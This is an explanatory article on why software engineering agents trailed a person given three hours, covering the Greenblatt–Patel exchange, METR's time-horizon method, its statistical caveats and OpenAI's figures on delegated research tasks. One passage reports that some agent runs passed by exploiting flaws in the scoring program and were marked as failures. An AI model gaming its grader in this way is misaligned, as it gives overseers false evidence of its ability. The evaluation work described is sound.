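# Why software engineering agents fall short of a person given three hours, and whether agentic skill or general ability is the limit

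## What was claimed about agents and a person with three hours?

A software engineering agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do programming work with little or no help from a person. A user describes the job in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's code, runs commands, changes files and tests the result. It may work for minutes or hours before it returns its work.

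In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that agents working alone on software could not match a person given three hours. He thought the agents were usually bad at acting as agents or else generally confused, and that failure to learn on the job was not the main problem. The comparison applied to the agents of that time. By April 2026 he was reporting, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that agents could often complete very large jobs whose results are easy to check. It is less clear whether his explanation for their failures is out of date, because agents still fail at some work and the reason is still disputed.

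### What an agent does during a long task

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot run commands. An agent is a language model run in a loop where it chooses actions, sees their results and continues until it stops or is stopped. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each reply from the model is either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software runs the command, adds the output to the earlier text and calls the model again. One job can take hundreds of these rounds.

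*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a task rated at eight hours of skilled human work. The agent receives a Python program that tests trading decisions against past data. It must make the program about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor, while keeping everything the program already does. An agent would probably start by opening the source files and running the program to find the slow part. It would then write a replacement, run tests that compare the old results with the new ones, read the error messages and revise. Once the tests pass and the program is fast enough, it submits. Nobody tells it along the way whether its plan is sensible or whether it has checked enough. In the simplest setup that Kwa and colleagues used, the model issued one command at a time until it judged its answer ready or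 reached a usage limit.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop. Many developers call the same thing a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, but acknowledges that usage has not settled.

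The scaffold can determine whether a long job succeeds. A long job can fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Once a session's history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a job the model may be working from a condensed record of its earlier work. Kwa and colleagues changed the scaffold for one OpenAI model, o1, because it seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from its environment. At each step, the new scaffold had o1 propose and score six possible commands, then ran the one with the highest score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is a test of the model and the scaffold together. A failed run therefore does not by itself show which of them caused the failure. To find out, researchers read the trajectory, the full record of the agent's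 reasoning, actions and results in one attempt.

### The exchange of June 2025

Greenblatt was replying to *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), an essay published on 2 June 2025 by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argued that the main obstacle to useful AI workers was the lack of continual learning, meaning that models do not get better at a job with practice and feedback, as employees do. Much of his evidence came from his own office, where he had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten and still hired people for the work.

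Greenblatt posted his reply to Patel's essay on Twitter and then copied it under the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025). He agreed with much of the essay, including that learning on the job is very useful and that today's systems, without further progress, would not automate office work on a massive scale. But in a list of what he called quibbles, he wrote that on many useful tasks, and in his opinion most, AIs are "limited by something other than 'learning on the job'". He gave the example of software engineering, where he said AIs "fail to match humans with 3 hours of time" and are typically limited by "being bad agents or by being generally dumb/confused".

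Greenblatt suggested that the agent either acts badly or is confused, but he did not choose between these causes or estimate how often each applies. An agent that acts badly might improve with a better scaffold or more training at long tasks, while a confused one needs a more capable model. He also qualified his claim with "typically", and he found it entirely plausible that learning was the limit for the podcasting tasks Patel described. Both men could have been right about the work each had in mind. Patel had already said that he expected written summaries of past work to be brittle in fields other than software, which is largely text. Even in software, though, he complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid a hard-won improvement once a summary had replaced the session's history.

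Greenblatt offered no data for the comparison, but it fits the measurements of the time reasonably well. Kwa and colleagues estimated that o3, then among the best models, would succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people about 110 minutes.

Someone with only three hours has little time to learn a job. If an agent loses even to that person, the reason cannot be that it lacks the months of experience that make a long-serving employee valuable. But this argument works only if the person has no earlier experience of the project, and Greenblatt did not specify who the person was. A developer who has maintained a project for years brings that experience into the three hours. When Kwa and colleagues took problems from their own organisation's code and gave them to outside contractors, the contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The fair comparison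 for Greenblatt's argument is therefore with a low-context worker, meaning a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a contractor or a recent hire.

### Three explanations of one failed run

The exchange leaves three candidate explanations, Greenblatt's two and Patel's one, and each needs a definition firm enough to test.

Agency, or agentic skill, is skill at acting over many steps. It includes choosing tools, planning, tracking progress, checking work and recovering from errors. General capability is the ability to understand and reason across many kinds of task, including those a model answers in one step without tools. Learning on the job is lasting improvement at a particular job through experience and feedback from doing it.

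The last of these is broader than the technical sense of continual learning. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel defines continual learning as changes to a model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, that result from its use in the world. He also describes the rival view that a model able to hold six months of work in its context window might not need such changes. An employer would hardly care which method produced the improvement, as long as it lasted. Anything a model learns during a session and loses when it ends does not count.

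Suppose the agent working on the trading program has rewritten the slow part, and the test that compares old and new results fails. The agent keeps editing its code and rerunning the test, but gets the same error each time until it has used up its allowance. The error persists because the test loads an older copy of the program installed elsewhere on the machine, so editing the source files has no effect on the result.

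The case is invented, but real agents have behaved this way. Kwa and colleagues classed 12 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 as repeating failed actions, and 2 of 32 failed runs by the later o1. In *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two professional engineers reviewed 257 failed runs from code repair, business workflows and cloud operations, and classed 26 of them as loops of retries without progress. These labels record what the agents did but not why they did it, which is where the three explanations differ.

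If agency is the limit, the model already has the knowledge it needs. Shown the error and asked why an edit might have no effect, it would suggest that the test is loading a different copy of the code. During the run, it responds to a string of identical results with another small edit, without checking why the earlier edits had no effect or whether the approach is wrong.

If general capability is the limit, the model does not properly understand how the program finds its own code. It attributes the error to an arithmetic mistake, and would do so even if someone gave it the error and the relevant files in a single question. Teaching it to pause and reconsider would mostly lead to more wrong diagnoses.

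On the third account, the agent lacks knowledge specific to the project. For example, everyone on the team may know that the project needs reinstalling before each test, but nobody has written it down. The agent may have spent an afternoon solving the same problem a week earlier, but it starts the new job without remembering the solution. A good contractor could also miss the step on the first day, but would remember it after that.

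### What each explanation predicts

A single trajectory often fits all three explanations. Changing one thing and measuring the effect on the success rate gives better evidence, because the explanations then predict different results.

| Test | If agency is the limit | If general capability is the limit | If learning on the job is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the decisive problem as one question, with the relevant files | It usually solves the problem | It usually fails | It succeeds once the question includes the team's unwritten knowledge |
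| Improve the scaffold and keep the model | Large gains, above all from help with planning and checking | Small gains | Gains mainly from notes and memory that carry over between jobs |
| Lengthen the task but keep each step easy | Success falls | Success holds up better | Success holds up unless the steps need local knowledge |
| Keep the task short but make the ideas hard | Success holds up | Success falls | Little change |
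| Compare the agent with a newcomer and with a veteran of the project | It trails both | It trails both | It keeps up with the newcomer and trails the veteran |
| Compare many models on one-step questions and on long tasks | The two rankings can differ | The two rankings largely agree | Neither ranking shows who would improve over months in a job |

None of these tests cleanly separates agentic skill from general ability. Whoever writes the single question has already picked out the files that matter, which was part of the agent's job. It is also debatable whether noticing what matters counts as agency or understanding. Kwa and colleagues describe agents that knew a guide to unfamiliar software was stored on the same machine, but typically guessed at how the software worked and opened the guide only after an error. This could be a bad habit or a poor grasp of what they did not know.

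Comparing the models with both newcomers and veterans is perhaps the most direct check on Patel's explanation, and in one small case the result was mixed. One of the problems Kwa and colleagues took from their own organisation's code required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed about five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, so local knowledge clearly mattered a great deal. Yet the models failed in all 30 attempts at a job the contractor had largely managed, which suggests they lacked something besides local knowledge. This is only one problem, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

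In a later interview (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, August 2026), Greenblatt roughly estimated that an AI could, in an hour, understand a codebase as well as a person does after perhaps a few weeks, but not as well as someone who had worked on it for two years. If that is right, an agent's lack of experience with the code should be a small disadvantage against a newcomer with three hours and a considerable one against someone who has worked on it for years.

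The explanations also overlap. In the same June 2025 reply, Greenblatt said that AIs learn from experience less well than people do because they gain less from each piece of feedback and are worse at judging reliably whether they have done something well. The second weakness would also lead an agent to submit faulty work during an ordinary task, which is a failure of agency. He added that people often count speed of learning as part of intelligence, which makes it harder to separate from general capability. A new model that judges its own work better could therefore improve in learning, agency and general capability at once, and we could not tell from its higher scores which of them had been the limit.

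## How is an agent compared with a person given a few hours?

Researchers compare agents with people in two ways. They can give both the same amount of time for a task, called a time budget, and see which scores higher. Or they can time skilled people on many tasks, use these human task times to measure difficulty, and see how hard a task the agent can complete. Greenblatt's phrase "humans with 3 hours of time" describes a time budget. Most published figures, including the 110 minutes for o3, use human task times, so they do not answer his question directly.

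METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has used both designs. Kwa and colleagues did their work there.

### The same time budget for people and agents

METR released RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, in November 2024. Kwa and colleagues list its seven original tasks. One starts from a small language model whose stored representations of words are in the wrong order, and the contestant must recover as much of the original performance as possible. Another is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. A third allows only small training runs, and the contestant must use them to predict the best balance between model size and length of training for a much larger run. Every solution to these tasks gets a score, and further work can raise it.

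The human contestants were skilled contractors who were told to get the best score they could in eight hours. They could use AI tools, which may have raised the scores that agents were compared with.

This design fits Greenblatt's claim well because it fixes the hours and compares the results. The winner may depend on how many hours are allowed. An agent that writes code quickly could lead after two hours but trail after eight if the person learns more from each experiment.

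Kwa and colleagues later reused RE-Bench, setting the pass mark for each task at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it. OpenAI's o3 reached the mark in 40% of its runs and the smaller o4-mini in 27%. No other model in their comparison got above 11%. By March 2026, METR (2026) had reported success rates of 86% to 100% on four of the five RE-Bench tasks still in use for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February. On open-ended machine learning problems with a numerical score, agents went in about a year from usually falling short of the average human result after eight hours to usually reaching it.

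A time limit means less for an agent than for a person. Agents write code much faster, and several copies can try the same task at once. Kwa and colleagues note that keeping the best of several attempts can substantially improve results on some of these tasks, so the outcome can depend on whether the experimenter uses eight hours for one long run or many short ones. An agent may also stop making much progress before its time runs out. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a wider set of tasks in late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, but allowing more than five million brought only modest gains.

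### Human task time and the time horizon

The other design avoids having to decide how long an agent should have by measuring its time horizon, the human task time at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

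METR began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password, take a person a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours. A program scores every task.

Next, METR times people as they attempt the tasks. For all but the shortest tasks, it hires outside contractors, professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average and mostly attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. It pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. Since the contractors do not know the project beforehand, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, which is the kind of low-context worker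 Greenblatt's argument requires.

METR then combines the times of those who succeeded by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people need one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is three hours, while the ordinary average is four hours and twenty minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples, with about as many people taking three times the typical time as a third of it, and because it predicted the models' results better. One of the paper's main authors later estimated, in a note for METR, that an ordinary average would have made the task times about 25% longer. When nobody tried a task or too few people succeeded, METR relies mostly on expert estimates.

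In the original study, each agent tried each task about eight times, and by 2026 METR was using six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and mark them as failures. This can change whether an agent's horizon is above three hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with such runs marked as failures, and 3 hours 50 minutes with them counted as successes.

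Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each agent. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Its formula can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human task time and H is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals H, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, it works in doublings: going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. The number b is the slope, which sets how large that factor is. A computer finds the values of H and b that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the result.

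### GPT-5 and a three-hour task

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two months after Greenblatt's comment. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. These two numbers are enough to calculate its chance of completing a three-hour task.

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so at 26 minutes b × log₂(137/26) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Going from 26 to 137 minutes takes about 2.40 doublings, so b is about 0.58. A three-hour task is about 0.39 doublings longer than the 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The odds of success are then exp(−0.58 × 0.39), or about 0.80 to 1, which is a 44% chance. The same curve gives about 67% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

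The curve is shallow, so an agent's success rate doesn't jump when its horizon passes three hours. GPT-5's horizon was 43 minutes short of three hours, but its success rate on a three-hour task was only six percentage points lower than it would have been with a three-hour horizon.

The chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length, so the 44% figure doesn't apply to each three-hour task. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which kind of task the agent gets, and another attempt at the same task often gives the same result.

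Within eight months, estimates of GPT-5's 50% horizon went from below three hours to above it and then to about three hours, though the model had not changed. The first estimate was 137 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, corrected some old ones and moved to different testing software, and its estimate rose to 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480 minutes. If the slope stays the same, the new estimate gives a 54% chance of success on a three-hour task, and the two ends of the interval give 41% and 69%. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In April *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) put GPT-5 at about three hours.

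### What would it mean to match a person with three hours?

A human task time of three hours is the typical time of the people who succeeded, and about half of them needed longer. If someone had stopped every contractor after three hours, those slower people would have failed, along with everyone who would never have succeeded. A 50% horizon of three hours therefore doesn't by itself mean that an agent equals a person who has three hours.

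METR's records suggest that a contractor stopped after three hours would complete a three-hour task roughly 26% to 31% of the time. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successful human attempts on the longer tasks. They give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another. The second count excludes attempts that did not qualify. The success rate was therefore between 51% and 62%, and the estimate halves it by assuming that half of the successful people finish a three-hour task within three hours. The true figure for tasks of this length may be lower, because contractors often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks.

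However, many of the failures are weak evidence of what people can do. The payment scheme rewarded successes, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and starting another task. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and some stopped for no clear reason. If all of these contractors would have succeeded with enough time and a better incentive, the success rate at three hours would be 50%. A fair figure for a competent newcomer is between a quarter and a half.

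Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a slope in that range gives o3 about a 40% chance of completing a three-hour task. In June 2025, the best agents therefore fell short of a contractor who always succeeds eventually, but they already did better than METR's contractors would have if stopped at three hours. On tidy tasks with automatic scoring, whether Greenblatt's comparison was true depends on how much of the contractors' failure one attributes to the payment scheme. His claim, however, was about useful software work in general, which is often less tidy.

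Kwa and colleagues also calculated the contractors' time horizon, using the same method as for the agents. They paid people for up to eight hours per task, so they expected a horizon of about eight hours. The result was about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low for the reasons above.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the human results as reported and proposes another test. It plots the success rates of people and of an agent against task length and finds the length at which the two curves cross. Up to that length, the agent is more reliable than the people. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The essay is right that "matching" people should be judged against what people achieve, not against a fixed 50% success rate. But when the two curves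 fall at similar rates, a small shift in either one moves the crossing point a long way, and the payment scheme distorted the human curve.

### Too few long tasks

METR's roughly 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so few of them fall near any one length. In a note on the method's limits, METR acknowledges a shortage of tasks longer than two hours. The January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. With so few tasks, the results depend a good deal on chance. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and says it often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

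A handful of tasks can move the result past three hours. METR found seven faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Leaving them out raised the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28% each, which would take GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 55. METR warns that this check was one-sided, because METR looked for faults only in failed runs and so could only find reasons to raise the score. A few tasks affect the result even more for stronger agents, which pass most of the hard tasks. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

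METR replies that it mainly set out to measure the rate of progress. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every agent's horizon, so comparisons between agents and the trend over time are more reliable than any single figure. This is a good defence of the trend, but it does little to support a claim about three hours, which depends on the horizon's actual length.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human task time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) tested this with METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes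 was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes 2 minutes. Elsewhere, the curve was close to a straight line.

One possible reason is that people spend part of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes a task longer without making the problem harder. In recordings of contractors doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues saw this take between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

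Nguyen and Fithian judged their curves by how well they predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. On all 12 of their measures, the new curves predicted better than a version of METR's method. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of 2023 and 2024. Three hours is well beyond the flat stretch, so the finding casts little doubt on figures for agents near that mark. It does change the account of earlier progress, because an increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

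METR had already given reasons for not using a spline. It wanted a method that readers could easily understand, it had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and it has to fit the curve about 300,000 times to calculate its results and their margins of error. But the simple curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and stretch its far end. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

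*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, makes a stronger objection to the 80% horizon, arguing that METR overstates it by a factor of about ten. On this account, METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but harder tasks of that length lower the true horizon more than easier ones raise it. Nguyen and Fithian instead treat METR's curve as an estimate of average success across all tasks of a given length, which would already include the hard ones. When METR tested other curves, the 80% horizons of recent models mostly rose, in some cases doubling. A tenfold overstatement therefore looks doubtful, but the 80% horizon depends more on the choice of method than the 50% horizon does.

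### Errors in the human times

Human task times are estimated from a few people's attempts or by an expert, though the formula treats them as known. Nguyen and Fithian say that a task usually has about four attempts, and that 29% of the tasks in the enlarged collection rely on an expert's estimate. METR compared people who had done the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, or between one and nine hours for a three-hour task. For expert estimates, the factor was four.

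Random errors in the recorded human times bias the horizon estimates. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high by chance, so agents that succeed on them get too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the strongest agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. The effect on 50% horizons was small for models before Claude Opus 4.5, including o3 and GPT-5. The same errors made 80% horizons too low, but raising GPT-5's by 20% to correct for this would still leave it with about a 44% chance of succeeding on a three-hour task.

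*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) suggests that the problem goes beyond the size of the horizons. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to study how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In METR's enlarged collection, the answer depended on how the human times had been obtained. Zhao also points out that the risk could appear to rise because human time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty. To tell whether the rise is real, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths, but METR's data contain each task at only one.

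### Which people?

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is certainly small. METR used its own staff for the tasks that take seconds, but outside contractors for the tasks relevant to a three-hour comparison. METR accepts that the contractors are not typical and that the choice of people affects the result. The contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the human times and makes the agents look weaker. The best engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, would be faster still.

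On the other hand, METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because a professional normally knows the project. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code applied here, a three-hour task would take someone who knew the code 10 to 36 minutes. The real gap on METR's tasks should be smaller, since METR designed them to need little background knowledge. Its horizons are a reasonable guide to how an agent compares with a capable newcomer, but they would still overstate how well the agent compares with the person who usually does the job.

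## Do agents still lose to a person with three hours?

The best agents no longer lose to a person with three hours on well-defined programming tasks that are scored automatically. They passed the three-hour mark between August 2025 and May 2026, depending on how reliable they must be. Agents do less well in records of real work at AI companies. At OpenAI, agents working without human help complete slightly under half of the research jobs that would take a person two to four hours.

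### From o3 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has published two series of time horizons. Time Horizon 1.0 uses the original tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 uses the larger set from January 2026. The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR reports them. The January 2026 column predates METR's correction of a curve-fitting error that March, so its figures may be up to a sixth too high. The last column gives rounded figures published after the correction.

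| Model | Released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | about 3 h |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min (1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min) | – | – |
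| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | about 12 h (5 h to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | – | 16 h or more |

At a 50% success rate, o3 was below three hours in both series, and GPT-5 was borderline. The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is slightly above the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR first reported, but still under three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model in the table to clearly pass three hours in both series, although the low end of its interval was still below. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 was above three hours. METR could not rule out a 60% reduction for errors in the human times, but that would still leave Opus 4.6 at almost five hours.

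In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR writes that in mid-January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though she did not take that number literally. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

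The agents took longer to become reliable. At an 80% success rate, o3's horizon was 20 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Seven months later Opus 4.5 had reached only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, even though its 50% horizon was three times as long as o3's. Claude Mythos Preview then reached four hours at 80%, according to the author and investor Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. It is the only model in the table known to have passed three hours at that rate. Some of the increase may come from the change of tasks.

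The calculation that gave GPT-5 a 44% chance of completing a three-hour task gives about 57% for Opus 4.5 and 84% for Mythos Preview. If METR's contractors had been stopped after three hours, they would have completed between a quarter and a half of such tasks. Greenblatt's comparison therefore no longer held on this kind of work by the end of November 2025, even if every contractor who gave up did so because of the payment scheme.

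In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected to the excitement over the Mythos result. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The curve for Mythos Preview does fall quickly as the required success rate rises. If its shape holds, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. But METR's contractors failed far more often than one time in 20, so a 95% standard is much stricter than matching a person with three hours.

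### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR was short of hard tasks, so it added more in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Some of the new tasks should take people far longer than those in the earlier collections, and others are more open-ended. The update covers publicly available models and concentrates on skills that matter for AI research and development.

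The rise continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, which is more than ten times three hours. The length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so "a week" is much less certain than the two or three hours that METR measured for GPT-5, when it had timed people on many of the tasks.

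But models did poorly on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

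The models still improved. METR rated the evaluation designs of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the models had been clearly below it. The bar must be lower than what METR would want to use, since its staff found none of the designs useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. There were only a few judgment tasks. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as welcoming the more creative tests but saying a fuller understanding needs much more work.

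These results are a poor fit for a three-hour comparison. The evaluation designs had to meet a standard set by METR's researchers, and many people might also fail to design a useful evaluation in three hours. The philosophy task compared models with people, but it is quite different from software engineering. The results do show that a model can have a week-long horizon on checkable tasks and still fail at a research task that METR's staff do in their jobs.

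### The same amount of money

In July 2026 METR tried another comparison, which is closer to Greenblatt's wording because it gives people and agents equal resources. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes this "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which a person and an agent produce the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below that amount, and less on budgets above it.

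METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods put the human work needed for each 1% gain in speed at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six models start from a record set in March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 per run.

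The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work. The best agents should therefore beat a person given three hours, which would cost $450, but they would lose to someone given a full working week, which would cost $6,000.

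METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. It is also an average over a long project, in which contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Someone with only three hours might well find no improvement, so the agents' advantage on small budgets may partly reflect how little anyone can do in that time on a program that others have already optimised 82 times.

### What agents complete at OpenAI

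OpenAI has twice looked at the jobs its employees give to agents, rather than at tasks chosen by benchmark designers. It published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026.

According to the November report, agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are the published figures closest to Greenblatt's claim as he stated it, because they cover useful work and tasks of about the right length.

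OpenAI's method, as it explained in September, differs from METR's for both the hours and the successes. An AI agent acting as a classifier reads records of employees' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the coding agent succeeded. Nobody times a person on the same task. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and did not plot any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. By November it had revised the method, but the human hours were still estimates.

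The errors could understate or overstate what agents can do. An unclear request or a broken tool can make a capable agent fail. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. If the classifier misses those mistakes, it counts the job as a success. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also removes more of the jobs whose quality is hard to judge, and METR's judgment tasks suggest that agents do those jobs badly.

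The success rate varies greatly with the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's November report and from coverage of the same research in TechRadar and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows may overlap because communication and analysis are broader categories than the rest.

| Kind of work | Success rate of agents working alone |
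|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Software engineering is mostly in the lower half of the table. Agents do best at watching a process or answering a question, and worst at building software that has to work inside a large existing system. The 46% therefore probably overstates how well they do at software engineering, although the figures by kind of work may cover tasks of other lengths.

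Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The success rate would rise even with the same model if researchers have learned which jobs agents are bad at and stopped delegating them. If they have instead begun delegating harder jobs, the agents have improved more than the figures suggest. The September report offers some support for the second possibility, since it found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks.

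Agents do better with help. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human intervention helps reconcile this with a 35% success rate on jobs of four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful jobs of that length involved at least one human intervention.

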